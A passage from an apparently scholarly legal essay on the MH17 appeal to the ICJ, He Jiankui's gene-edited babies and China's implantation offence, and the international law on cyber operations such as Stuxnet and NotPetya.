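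The Council gave its reasons on 30 June 2025, and *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026) reproduces the main passage. The Council first considered the ban on weapons in Article 3 bis and the Charter rights that the article preserves. It then considered Article 89, which says the Convention does not affect the "freedom of action" of belligerents or neutrals in a war. It concluded that a state does not violate Article 3 bis if its use of force complies with the Charter, or if its operations in an armed conflict comply with humanitarian law, the law on how wars are fought. This implies that an unlawful attack on an airliner still breaks the rule in wartime.

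Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. Its main legal argument is that the Convention does not apply to armed conflict at all, so the Council had no jurisdiction. Article 89 gives this argument some support because it does not require a belligerent to act lawfully. On Russia's reading, shooting down an airliner in a war might still violate humanitarian law, but ICAO could not judge it. The Council was able to decide the case because it in effect brought humanitarian law into Article 3 bis.

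The Council's reading is easier to defend if "freedom of action" means freedom from the Convention's ordinary restrictions, such as the duty to keep air routes open, and doesn't include permission to kill passengers. A ban that lapsed whenever fighting began would also protect airliners least where air defences are most active. Pezzano argues instead that an aggressor cannot use Article 89 to benefit from a war it started. He concedes that this would be hard to apply here because there is no authoritative finding that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

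Another difficulty is that Pezzano reads "war" in Article 89 as a conflict between states, while Russia denied taking part in the fighting in 2014 and described it as internal to Ukraine. On that description, there was no war between states, so the exception for belligerents and neutrals might not apply.

JURIST's *Russia files appeal against UN Aviation Council MH17 decision* summarises Russia's other complaints. Russia argues that the Council used an improper standard of proof and that the investigation was biased. It also suggests that separatists captured the launcher from Ukraine, and blames Ukraine for not closing its airspace. If the Court accepted the arguments about evidence, it could reverse the decision without saying anything new about Article 3 bis.

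The Court has not settled how closely it will examine that evidence. Its earlier rulings on appeals from the Council concerned only preliminary objections. Foysal (2025), in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, expects the Court to review both law and fact for the first time, but thinks it should give some weight to the Council's assessment of the investigators' reports. Russia did not take part in the final phase of the ICAO proceedings, which makes its complaints about how the Council handled the evidence less sympathetic.

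The appeal was still pending in late 2026. In June a Russian foreign ministry official said Russia would soon submit its written memorial and hearings would follow, according to РИА Новости's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026). In November the ministry's spokeswoman said that Russia was relying on nine grounds, that the case had reached the merits and that the Council's decision was frozen, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). The Convention does suspend such a decision during an appeal. The Dutch government's *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026) notes that the European Court of Human Rights also found Russia responsible in 2025. That finding does not depend on the Chicago Convention, so it would stand even if Russia won at the ICJ.

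A second appeal may eventually bring back the question that the *Vincennes* incident left open, whether a mistaken shot breaks the rule. In January 2020 Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran said the operator had mistaken it for a cruise missile. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain took Iran to the ICAO Council. Iran's application of April 2025 (ICJ, 2025) challenges the Council's decision on a preliminary objection, so the judges can decide the appeal without ruling on mistaken shots.

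## He Jiankui and the ban on heritable gene editing

The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had created the world's first gene-edited babies. Other scientists condemned him almost at once, but no treaty followed, whereas governments had adopted a new rule for airliners within eight months of the loss of Flight 007. China later made what he had done a specific crime, but most of the other rules against it are older than the case.

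Heritable editing, often called germline editing, changes the DNA of an egg, sperm cell or early embryo used to start a pregnancy. The child normally carries the change in nearly every cell, including the reproductive cells, so later generations can inherit it.

### The rules before November 2018

One binding treaty already covered heritable gene editing. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13*, allows an intervention on the human genome only if its "aim" is not to change the genes of the patient's descendants. The Convention has been in force since 1999 and binds the 30 states that have ratified it, according to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. China has not ratified it. Neither have Germany and the United Kingdom, though the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention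 Continues to Ban Germline Editing* notes that both ban heritable editing in their own law.

Even this text leaves one term, "aim", open to interpretation. The drafters chose it so that the article would not forbid treatments such as chemotherapy, which can damage a patient's eggs or sperm as a side effect. But a doctor who edits an embryo might argue that the aim is to spare one child a disease, and that the effect on grandchildren is also a side effect. Most lawyers still read Article 13 as a ban, but Beriain, Armaza and Sánchez (2019) disputed that reading in *Human germline editing is not prohibited by the Oviedo Convention*.

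China had rules against implanting edited embryos but hardly any penalties for breaking them. The Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) explains that China's 2003 ethics guidelines allowed scientists to edit human embryos for research, but not to grow them for more than 14 days or implant them in a person or an animal. The guidelines set no punishment. Separate rules on fertility treatment also barred genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction, and a clinic that broke them faced a fine of up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,300).

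In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington wrote, in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing*, that any clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. He Jiankui later said that a 2017 report by the US National Academies had given him the green light, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Are we mapping a path to CRISPR babies?* This is a poor defence, because the report would have limited trials to preventing serious disease where no reasonable alternative existed. But unlike a flat prohibition, it left open the possibility of trials.

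### The twins and the trial

He Jiankui targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter white blood cells. People who inherit two copies of the gene with the same 32-letter deletion are highly resistant to those strains. He Jiankui used the editing tool CRISPR to try to disable the gene in embryos from couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. Clinics could already wash the sperm to prevent the father from infecting the child, so the edit could protect the children only against infection later in life.

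The editing may not have made either twin resistant to HIV, and nobody has shown publicly that it did. According to He Jiankui's own data, neither girl received the natural deletion in the CCR5 gene. One had new mutations in both copies of the gene, which probably disable it, while her sister kept one normal copy and so probably gained little protection. There were also signs of mosaicism, meaning that the editing had changed only some of an embryo's cells.

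More than a hundred Chinese scientists quickly signed a letter calling the experiment crazy. He Jiankui then defended it in Hong Kong, at the second international summit on genome editing. The organisers called it irresponsible in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) and listed its flaws: an inadequate medical reason, a poorly designed protocol, a failure to protect the research subjects, and a lack of transparency. These flaws concern how and why he ran this particular experiment, and an open, well-designed trial aimed at a fatal disease might have none of them.

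The National Association of Science Writers' *Heritable consequences* objects that the scientists were condemned for crossing an ethical line that "had never been explicitly drawn". That fairly describes the international position, but China's own rules had expressly prohibited implanting edited embryos for fifteen years.

Prosecutors still had no offence that specifically covered editing embryos, so they charged He Jiankui with illegal medical practice. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court found that the team had forged ethical review documents, and it confirmed that a third edited child had been born. Illegal medical practice applies only to people without a doctor's licence, which He Jiankui did not have, so a licensed fertility doctor who edited the same embryos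 would not have committed the offence.

### An offence built around implantation

China closed this gap a year later. The National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国刑法修正案（十一）* (2020), the eleventh amendment to the Criminal Law, made it a crime from 1 March 2021 to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo into a person or an animal, or a gene-edited or cloned animal embryo into a person. The maximum sentence is three years if the circumstances are "serious" and seven if they are "especially serious", but the article doesn't define either phrase.

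There is good evidence that the case caused the law. Ye writes in *On the Legal Interest of Illegally Implanting Gene-Edited or Cloned Embryos* that the incident prompted the new offence, and that the legislature explained the offence only briefly. The first draft, from June 2020, followed the trial even more closely than the final text did. Morrison Foerster's *China to Criminalize Human Genetic Resources Violations* reports that this draft treated implantation as a form of illegal medical practice. The final text covers implantation in a separate article, which applies whether or not the offender has a medical licence.

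The wording fits the 2003 guidelines at least as well as it fits the facts of 2018, since the guidelines also prohibited implantation and mentioned both humans and animals. As with the notification treaty after Chernobyl, the drafters seem to have given legal force to an existing rule that nobody had enforced.

The crime centres on implantation, which leaves several acts outside it. Tian (2024), in *非法植入基因编辑、克隆胚胎罪疑难问题探究*, argues that courts must exclude acts the provision does not name, and that it does not cover basic or preclinical experiments either. A laboratory that edits embryos and then destroys them commits no crime under this provision.

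Eggs and sperm are a harder case. If a clinic edits sperm and then uses it to fertilise an egg, every cell of the embryo may carry the change, although nobody edited the embryo itself. A prosecutor could argue that this is still a "gene-edited" embryo, but a defendant could reasonably reply that criminal offences should be read narrowly. Chinese officials already had broader language in the draft health regulations of early 2019, the *生物医学新技术临床应用管理条例（征求意见稿）*, which covered work on germ cells, fertilised eggs and embryos that someone later implants. The law firm Han Kun (2025) describes nearly identical wording in the final regulations. The wider definition therefore governs the supervision of clinical research, while the criminal law keeps the narrower one.

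The article does not cover editing a living patient either. In November 2026 Chinese authorities fired the two researchers who had led a gene-editing trial in which a child died. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) reports that investigators found the team had failed to flag warning signs from a safety study in primates and had left the death out of its paper. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) reports that the girl was six and her condition was not life-threatening. Other offences might apply to such conduct, but the one China created after the He Jiankui scandal does not, even though this trial did more obvious harm.

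The offence is stricter than the scientists' statements in one respect. The preceding article, on genetic resources, punishes only conduct "in violation of relevant state regulations". The implantation article has neither that limit nor an exception for medical need, so on its face it would cover even a careful trial that the authorities had approved. Li Fenjing, in *人类胚胎基因犯罪刑法规制的检讨与探索*, criticised the amendment for this kind of breadth and would punish only seriously harmful editing with no medical purpose.

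### Did the ban harden?

China has clearly turned the summits' word "irresponsible" into a prohibition. Under an ethics guideline that its science ministry added in 2024, clinical research involving germline editing is "irresponsible and not permitted", in the translation quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Irresponsible’: China bans clinical research on germline human gene editing* (2024). But the guideline kept conditions much like those of 2015. Clinical research may be considered only once the benefits and risks are understood, safety and efficacy are resolved, and there is broad societal consensus.

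The summit statements themselves changed less, and not always in the direction of a stricter rule.

| Summit | Verdict on clinical use | Main conditions for changing it | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2015 | Irresponsible "unless and until" the conditions are met | Safety and efficacy resolved; "broad societal consensus"; regulatory oversight | Revisit the question regularly |
| Hong Kong, 2018 | "irresponsible at this time" | Risks addressed; compelling medical need; no reasonable alternative; independent oversight; long-term follow-up; "attention to societal effects" | Define a "translational pathway" towards trials |
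| London, 2023 | "unacceptable at this time" | Reasonable standards of safety and efficacy; legal approval; rigorous oversight | Continue public and international discussion |

Surprisingly, the Hong Kong statement that condemned He Jiankui also proposed working out a route to clinical trials, and it called only for attention to societal effects rather than societal consensus. Dickenson (2020), in *Challenging Heritable Human Genome Editing*, argued that the old consensus against heritable changes had collapsed and that experts were now mostly planning how to proceed. This slightly overstates the change. The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) no longer called for a pathway and stressed that the policy debate was unfinished, although it kept the words "at this time".

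The World Health Organization set up an expert committee soon after the announcement. Its 2021 framework mainly gives advice on how to govern the technology, with recommendations on registering trials, reporting unsafe research and dealing with people who travel to countries with weaker rules. It neither bans nor approves heritable editing. The Oviedo Convention did not change. In June 2021 its bioethics committee concluded that the conditions for modifying Article 13 "were not met", according to the Council of Europe's *Genome editing technologies*, and then clarified the article's scope.

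National law looks firmer. In a 2020 review of policies in 106 countries, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 that prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and none that expressly permitted it. However, many of these bans date from before 2018, so the case cannot have caused them. The American ban also predates the case. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that for about a decade Congress has used a short rider in its annual spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. This barrier would disappear if Congress failed to renew the rider in any year.

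South Africa may have moved the other way. In 2024 its national research ethics guidelines set out conditions for research into heritable editing, and critics took this as permission. Others pointed to the National Health Act, which restricts the genetic manipulation of embryos for reproductive cloning, but disagreed over whether that restriction also covers editing. The dispute is evidence that revulsion at the 2018 experiment had not led everyone to read the rules the same way.

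Seventy-five national bans also do not amount to customary international law without *opinio juris*, the belief among states that the practice is legally required. The scientists did not claim otherwise, and their 2015 statement accepted that each nation "ultimately has the authority to regulate activities under its jurisdiction". It is more defensible to conclude that the case tightened Chinese law and made existing bans elsewhere harder to relax for a few years.

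### What condemnation can do without a treaty

By 2025 the main pressure on the ban came from companies. That summer the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced plans for gene-edited babies, and NPR (2025) described Tie's company, then called Manhattan Project, as the first to announce such plans publicly. The company closed in March 2026, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. Undark reports that a second start-up, Preventive, was considering experiments outside the United States, possibly in the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries where Baylis and colleagues found possible exceptions. Tie has promised to work only in the United States and to comply with its laws, but the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie sees state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal prohibition.

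In May 2025, shortly before Tie's announcement, three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium. The call followed a conference they held that March, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). They repeated it in November, this time citing news of commercial plans. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the call has no legal force, although the three bodies hope it will guide legislatures. The call suggests that they did not think the reaction to He Jiankui had settled the matter.

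Condemnation seems to deter people who depend on their colleagues' good opinion. A 2026 article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society describes scientists who privately favour editing embryos but are mostly too timid to say so, "no doubt mindful of the fate" of He Jiankui. Institutions can also enforce professional disapproval through contracts. The Broad Institute, which licenses the newer and more precise editing tools, told Undark that its licences prohibit using them to modify the human germline. A start-up that needed those tools could lose access to them even if it broke no country's law. But investors do not need geneticists' approval, and a company can look for a different tool.

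An unwritten norm is also hard to apply to the next case. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli of Columbia University reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage, with no plan for a pregnancy. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that the gene-editing researcher Alexis Komor suggested the team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement". No written version of such an agreement supports that suggestion. The first summit's organisers wanted basic research on embryos to go ahead as long as nobody used them to establish a pregnancy, and the third summit's organisers said the same about research in general.

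In 2018, scientists agreed that He Jiankui's experiment was wrong, but for different reasons. Some thought heritable editing was wrong in itself, and others thought he had done it too early and badly. They could sign the same condemnation because his experiment failed by either standard. The Caroline letters, by contrast, gave later lawyers an agreed standard but left open whether the raid had met it.

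The rules would differ on a better experiment. A company might openly edit the embryos of a couple who would otherwise pass a fatal disease to every child, after years of safety work and with independent oversight. Such couples probably account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States, according to an analysis that Undark cites. The company would have avoided every flaw listed in Hong Kong, and its defenders could quote the 2018 statement in its favour, but in China the doctor who implanted the embryo could still go to prison.

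## Stuxnet, NotPetya and the unsettled law on cyber attacks

Groups of governments now condemn states they blame for cyber attacks by name, much as scientists condemned He Jiankui, but they seldom specify which legal rule the accused state broke. The two operations lawyers discuss most are Stuxnet, which wrecked machines at an Iranian nuclear plant, and NotPetya, which cost companies around the world billions of dollars. Stuxnet became the standard example of a cyber operation that counts as a "use of force", but mainly among scholars. The governments that blamed Russia for NotPetya made no legal claim that others could later quote.

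### A thousand centrifuges

Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010. It apparently targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges concentrated the isotope needed for reactor fuel or bombs.

The usual figure for Stuxnet's damage comes from a Washington think tank, the Institute for Science and International Security. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Centrifuges of this model often broke, but the number was higher than expected, and the think tank suggested Stuxnet as a possible cause. Ten months later, the institute (2011) stated as fact that the malware had destroyed about 1,000. The figure is still an inference from how many machines Iran replaced, and some of those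 would have failed without an attack.

Iran had about 9,000 centrifuges at the plant, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), and it kept adding to its stockpile of enriched uranium. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, quotes President Ahmadinejad, who in November 2010 admitted only to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges". The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that "Westerners" had sent a virus, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz*. Journalists have since reported that the United States and Israel were responsible, but neither government has officially admitted it.

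### When does code count as force?

The UN Charter does not define "use of force" or "armed attack", the threshold for self-defence. In *Nicaragua* (1986), a case about American support for the contra rebels, the International Court of Justice treated armed attacks as the gravest uses of force, distinguished from mere frontier incidents by their "scale and effects". It also held that the United States had used force against Nicaragua by arming and training the contras, but that simply giving them money was not a use of force. A state can therefore use force without destroying anything itself, and not everything that seriously harms a neighbour counts as force. Ten years later the Court added that the Charter's rules apply whatever weapons a state uses, which makes it hard to argue that software is exempt.

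The best-known attempt to apply these ideas to computers is the *Tallinn Manual*. Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Symposium* that NATO's cyber defence centre launched it in 2009, after hostile operations against Estonia and Georgia. Its experts finished the first edition in 2013. They took the Court's "scale and effects" test for armed attacks and also applied it to the lower threshold for a use of force. They considered a cyber operation a use of force if its scale and effects were comparable to those of a conventional operation that would be one. According to SecurityWeek, they agreed that, at a minimum, any cyber operation that "caused harm to individuals or damage ..." qualifies.

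For operations that do no such damage, the experts offered a list of factors that built on an article Schmitt had published in 1999. Foltz, writing in an American military journal, applied a version with seven factors to Stuxnet. The same seven can be applied to NotPetya:

| Factor | Question | Stuxnet | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm did it do? | About 1,000 broken machines, no known injuries | Very large costs, little clear physical destruction |
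| Immediacy | How quickly did the harm follow? | Over months | Within hours |
| Directness | Did the operation itself cause the harm? | Apparently, though some machines would have failed anyway | Yes, though much of it fell outside Ukraine |
| Invasiveness | How far did it intrude on the target state? | Into a guarded nuclear plant | Into government offices and many companies |
| Measurability | Can anyone count the harm? | Roughly, in centrifuges | Roughly, in money |
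| Presumptive legitimacy | Is this kind of act normally lawful, as propaganda is? | No | No |
| Responsibility | How closely was a state involved? | Very closely, by most accounts, but none admits it | Very closely, on the British and American account, which Russia denies |

The factors have no fixed weights, although severity matters most. They are meant to predict what states will probably consider when they classify an operation, not to serve as a rule. This makes them difficult to check, because the prediction can be tested only when a state classifies an attack.

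The experts easily agreed that Stuxnet met the lower threshold, since it had broken physical objects. Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that they unanimously considered it an act of force. They disagreed about whether its effects were severe enough for an armed attack. Those who thought so could draw a strong comparison with a bombing raid that destroyed 1,000 centrifuges, which almost anyone would consider an armed attack. The others could answer that nobody was hurt, the plant kept working and Iran itself had trouble distinguishing the damage from ordinary breakdowns.

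The disagreement affects what Iran could lawfully have done in response. If Stuxnet was a use of force but not an armed attack, Iran had suffered a serious wrong but could not lawfully respond with force. But the United States has long held that any illegal use of force can trigger the right of self-defence. Under that doctrine, calling Stuxnet a use of force would have given Iran an arguable right to strike back, so American officials have a good reason not to say whether it was one.

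### The silence about Stuxnet

Agreement among about twenty experts is not state practice, and states provided almost no practice on Stuxnet for the manual to describe. Because no government admitted the operation, none had to justify it. An official justification would have been very informative. A government might have argued that it was acting in anticipatory self-defence against a future Iranian bomb, though a plan that took years to carry out would have been hard to reconcile with Webster's "no moment for deliberation". Or it might have argued that breaking centrifuges with software was not a use of force.

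Iran never publicly claimed that it had suffered an armed attack, and it did not report any act of self-defence to the Security Council, as Article 51 would have required. It had practical reasons not to complain formally, since a complaint would have revealed how badly outsiders had penetrated its most sensitive site and required Iran to prove who they were. As with the early U-2 flights, a victim's silence about a covert operation is weak evidence that it accepts the operation as lawful.

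Stuxnet therefore did less to define "use of force" than its fame suggests. The scale and effects test dates from 1986, Schmitt's factors from 1999, and the Tallinn project from the year before anyone publicly identified the malware. Stuxnet became a standard example because it fits the physical-damage test so well. Foltz already described an emerging consensus that the physical damage made it a use of force. Compared with Stuxnet, an attack on data looks less like force, even when it causes far greater financial losses.

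### NotPetya and the statements of February 2018

On 27 June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to much of the world. It looked like ransomware, which locks files and demands payment, but its purpose was to disrupt. It interrupted banking, power, airport and metro services in Ukraine, where the security firm ESET located 80 per cent of the damage, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The Danish shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million. The Heritage Valley hospitals in Pennsylvania lost critical computer systems for about a week and administrative systems for almost a month.

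Estimates of the total cost vary widely. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* puts the losses of Heritage Valley, a FedEx subsidiary and a large drug manufacturer at nearly $1 billion. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* gives worldwide estimates of up to $10 billion. These figures don't establish whether NotPetya damaged "objects" in the legal sense. Fortune (2018) reported that Maersk had to replace tens of thousands of computers and servers, while the company's chairman described the work as reinstalling them. If the machines were ruined, the operation meets the Tallinn experts' minimum, but if they only needed new software, the answer is much less certain.

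On 15 February 2018 Britain publicly blamed Russia in the Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, and the White House followed within hours. Canada issued its statement through its signals intelligence agency, CSE (2018), and the Australian Government (2018) added its own finding. GCSB's *New Zealand joins international condemnation of NotPetya cyber-attack* sets out New Zealand's position. The five governments had clearly coordinated, but they did not all make the same accusation.

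| Government | Whom it blamed | Closest it came to a legal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The Russian government, "specifically the Russian military" | "disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty" |
| United States | "the Russian military" | "reckless and indiscriminate", with "international consequences" to follow |
| Australia | "Russian state sponsored actors" | None |
| Canada | "actors in Russia" | Opposition to "reckless and destructive criminal activities" |
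| New Zealand | No finding of its own, but support for its partners | None |

All five attributed the attack in the policy sense, meaning they publicly named who did it. Attribution in law means treating conduct as a state's own, and for that the differences in their wording matter. Official acts by a country's armed forces are automatically the state's conduct. For hackers outside the government, an accuser would usually have to show that the state instructed, directed or controlled them, and "state sponsored" may or may not mean that. Canada's phrase does not attribute the attack to the Russian state at all. At most, it raises the separate question of what Russia should have done about harmful activity on its territory.

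On the government's own view of the law, Britain's reference to "disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty" was a political criticism rather than an allegation of a specific breach. Jeremy Wright, the Attorney General, explained in May 2018 that Britain did not think international law contained a separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. "Indiscriminate" also has a legal meaning, because the law of armed conflict forbids indiscriminate attacks. The White House did not claim that Russia had broken that law, although it linked NotPetya to "the ongoing conflict" in Ukraine. Gavin Williamson, the British defence secretary, accused Russia of "ripping up the rulebook" but did not say which rule it had broken.

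Russia denied the accusation, and its London embassy complained that Britain had offered no evidence, according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018). Britain had published only its conclusion that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, and Wright maintained that the law did not oblige a state to disclose more. He may be right about public accusations, but a conclusion without evidence would not have met the standard of proof in the Corfu Channel case.

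### Sanctions and criminal charges

The United States also did not invoke international law when it imposed the promised consequences. In March 2018 it sanctioned Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, and several of its officers. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections* cites NotPetya together with election interference and attacks on infrastructure, and relies on an American statute and an executive order. The GRU had been under American sanctions since December 2016.

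The European Union first used its cyber sanctions on 30 July 2020. EEAS's *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks* lists travel bans and asset freezes against six people and three organisations over NotPetya and three other operations. CCDCOE's *Si vis cyber pacem, para sanctiones* treats the sanctions as a braver policy than naming and shaming. They were certainly harsher on the people listed, but they were legally very cautious, because the EU rules that authorise them distinguish such sanctions from holding a foreign state responsible for an attack.

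A government may refuse visas or criticise another state without first showing that it has suffered an unlawful act. But it needs such an act to justify a countermeasure, which is a response that would otherwise be illegal, such as breaking a treaty. The United States and the EU chose responses they considered lawful anyway, so they did not have to say what Russia had violated.

In October 2020 an American grand jury charged six GRU officers with computer fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft over NotPetya and other operations. In the McLeod case the United States government had accepted that an individual could not be held responsible for an official act, but in 2020 American prosecutors were willing to charge individuals over "crimes committed by Russian government officials". The indictment is good evidence that the United States considers such hacking criminal, but a fraud charge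 does not require anyone to decide whether the hacking was a use of force.

### What an insurance court made of "warlike"

Judges eventually had to classify NotPetya in an insurance dispute. Merck, the American drug company, had property policies that covered "all risks", and claimed about $1.4 billion after the malware infected more than 40,000 of its computers. That claim alone is larger than the Justice Department's figure for three victims together, which suggests how uncertain the totals are. The insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile/warlike action" by a government or its agents, in peace or war, and argued that it covered a Russian military operation.

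A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The appeals judges held that the exclusion required some kind of military action and did not cover malware that spread through accounting software to ordinary companies, even if a hostile government had released it. They reviewed older cases about the exclusion, most of which involved conventional warfare, and that model of war strongly influenced their reading. The trial judge had pointed out that insurers knew about state cyber attacks and could have changed their old wording. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

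The court interpreted an exclusion in an insurance policy and did not decide whether NotPetya was an act of war under international law. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer, because the insurer wrote them, and no such presumption applies to the UN Charter. An operation could also be a use of force under the Charter without being "warlike" as the policy uses the word.

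The Merck case did clearly affect how later policies were drafted. In August 2022, after the first ruling, the Lloyd's insurance market told its members to exclude certain losses caused by state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies. Under one set of model clauses, the main test is whether the government of the country where the computers are located has attributed the operation to another state or to people acting for it. A government that makes such an accusation can therefore leave its own companies without cover. Under such a clause, the White House statement would probably have been enough to exclude Merck's losses in the United States. A Canadian victim would have had a good argument that Canada's attribution to "actors in Russia" was not enough to exclude its losses.

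### Can repeated naming create law?

In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany examined eleven cyber operations from after the first Tallinn Manual came out in 2013, looking for signs that states had adopted the experts' rules. They found that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules, and that some states were more interested than others in making the law more certain. They also thought the growing need to respond together might make governments more favourable to the rules.

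The design is limited because outsiders can see only what governments disclose. Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* explains that the manual's main readers are the legal advisers who counsel ministers in private. An adviser might use it every week without a minister ever mentioning it. Boer's *Lex Lata Comes with a Date* raises a deeper doubt about what it means for states to use the rules. The experts set out to state the law as it stood in June 2012. If they got it right, states were bound by that law whether or not they cited the manual, and if they got it wrong, later citations would not change that. Mačák's *On the Shelf, but Close at Hand* is more positive about what rule books by private experts contribute to the law. Both objections have merit, but neither provides evidence that states accepted the rules. If states had accepted them,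 at least some should have invoked one when they had a real victim and a named culprit.

The simplest argument against treating these accusations as a source of law is that custom requires *opinio juris*, a sense of legal right or obligation. A government that calls an attack "reckless" shows disapproval, but states disapprove of many legal acts, including most spying. Custom also requires a general practice, and the accusers come mainly from a small group of Western allies. They may also be vague on purpose. Mačák recalls a 2018 newspaper report that US Cyber Command had targeted individual Russian hackers to protect the American midterm elections. A government that conducts such operations has reason to avoid a strict definition that its rivals could cite against it.

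The opposing argument relies on the repetition of such statements. Two months before the NotPetya statements, Britain had blamed North Korean actors for WannaCry, ransomware that hit 300,000 computers in 150 countries. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns North Korean actor for WannaCry attacks* gives nearly the same warning as its NotPetya statement, that Britain and its allies "will not tolerate malicious cyber activity". In October 2018 Britain went further and called a series of GRU operations a flagrant violation of international law, but again did not name the rule. In May 2022 the EU, the United States, Britain and others jointly blamed Russia for an attack on a commercial satellite network at the start of its invasion of Ukraine, as Inside Government reported. When Britain accused the GRU again in July 2025, New Zealand's foreign minister said that Russia's conduct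 undermined "agreed international rules and norms", according to Inside Government's *NZ joins international condemnation of Russian cyber attacks* (2025).

The accused states' replies probably help this side of the argument more than the states intended. Russia denied responsibility for NotPetya and pointed out that Russian computers were infected too, but it did not claim a right to release such malware. A state that disputes only the facts does not challenge the idea that the alleged conduct would be wrong.

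Repeated public accusations probably support a general expectation that states should not release destructive malware into other countries' economies. They are much weaker evidence for any particular legal rule, because the phrase "rules and norms" covers both binding law and voluntary UN commitments, and an accuser who uses it does not have to say which one applies. The governments could fix this quite easily with a joint statement that called an operation a prohibited use of force and gave reasons. That would be more useful to later lawyers than another ten condemnations.

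*Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, by Rebecca Ingber, helps explain why this has not happened. It studies the events that compel a government to decide what a legal rule means, and treats the Tallinn process as one of them. NotPetya did not compel such a decision, because governments could name, sanction and prosecute those they held responsible without an agreed view of the UN Charter. Requests from UN working groups have produced more written legal positions. In 2021, fifteen governments contributed theirs to a single UN collection.

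### What governments call force in 2026

Most governments that have published a national position accept that a cyber operation can be a use of force, and many adopt the test of scale and effects. They disagree about attacks that cause no physical damage. In the statements collected in CCDCOE's *Use of force*, Australia counts damage to a state's "functioning" as well as to people and objects. France said in 2019 that an operation without physical effects might qualify, and the Netherlands did not rule out that one with a very serious financial or economic impact could. In 2020, Israel described the test in terms of physical damage, injury or death, but left some room for further discussion.

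Norway's 2021 position is the most interesting for NotPetya because it lists "crypto viruses" and other digital sabotage against a country's power grid or financial system as possible uses of force. Britain had identified Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors as NotPetya's main targets. Norway's example fits the attack well, but ransomware had become so common by 2021 that Norway could easily have chosen it without thinking of NotPetya.

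The higher threshold, for an armed attack, is just as unsettled. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, which considers a hypothetical attack on a power grid, treats the lack of destructive effects as a strong reason not to call it an armed attack, but notes that some of the Tallinn experts would have counted severe but non-destructive attacks on critical infrastructure as armed attacks.

By late 2026, apparently no government had formally classified a specific cyber operation as a use of force in breach of the UN Charter. Albania came closest. In September 2022 it broke off diplomatic relations with Iran and expelled the Iranian embassy's staff, blaming Iran for a cyber attack that had shut down government websites and services that July. Prime Minister Edi Rama called the attack "state aggression", which could be read as a very serious legal charge because in UN usage aggression means the use of armed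 force by one state against another. But Albania did not invoke self-defence, and a state may break off diplomatic relations for any reason. The United States supported Albania and accused Iran of disregarding norms of peacetime behaviour.

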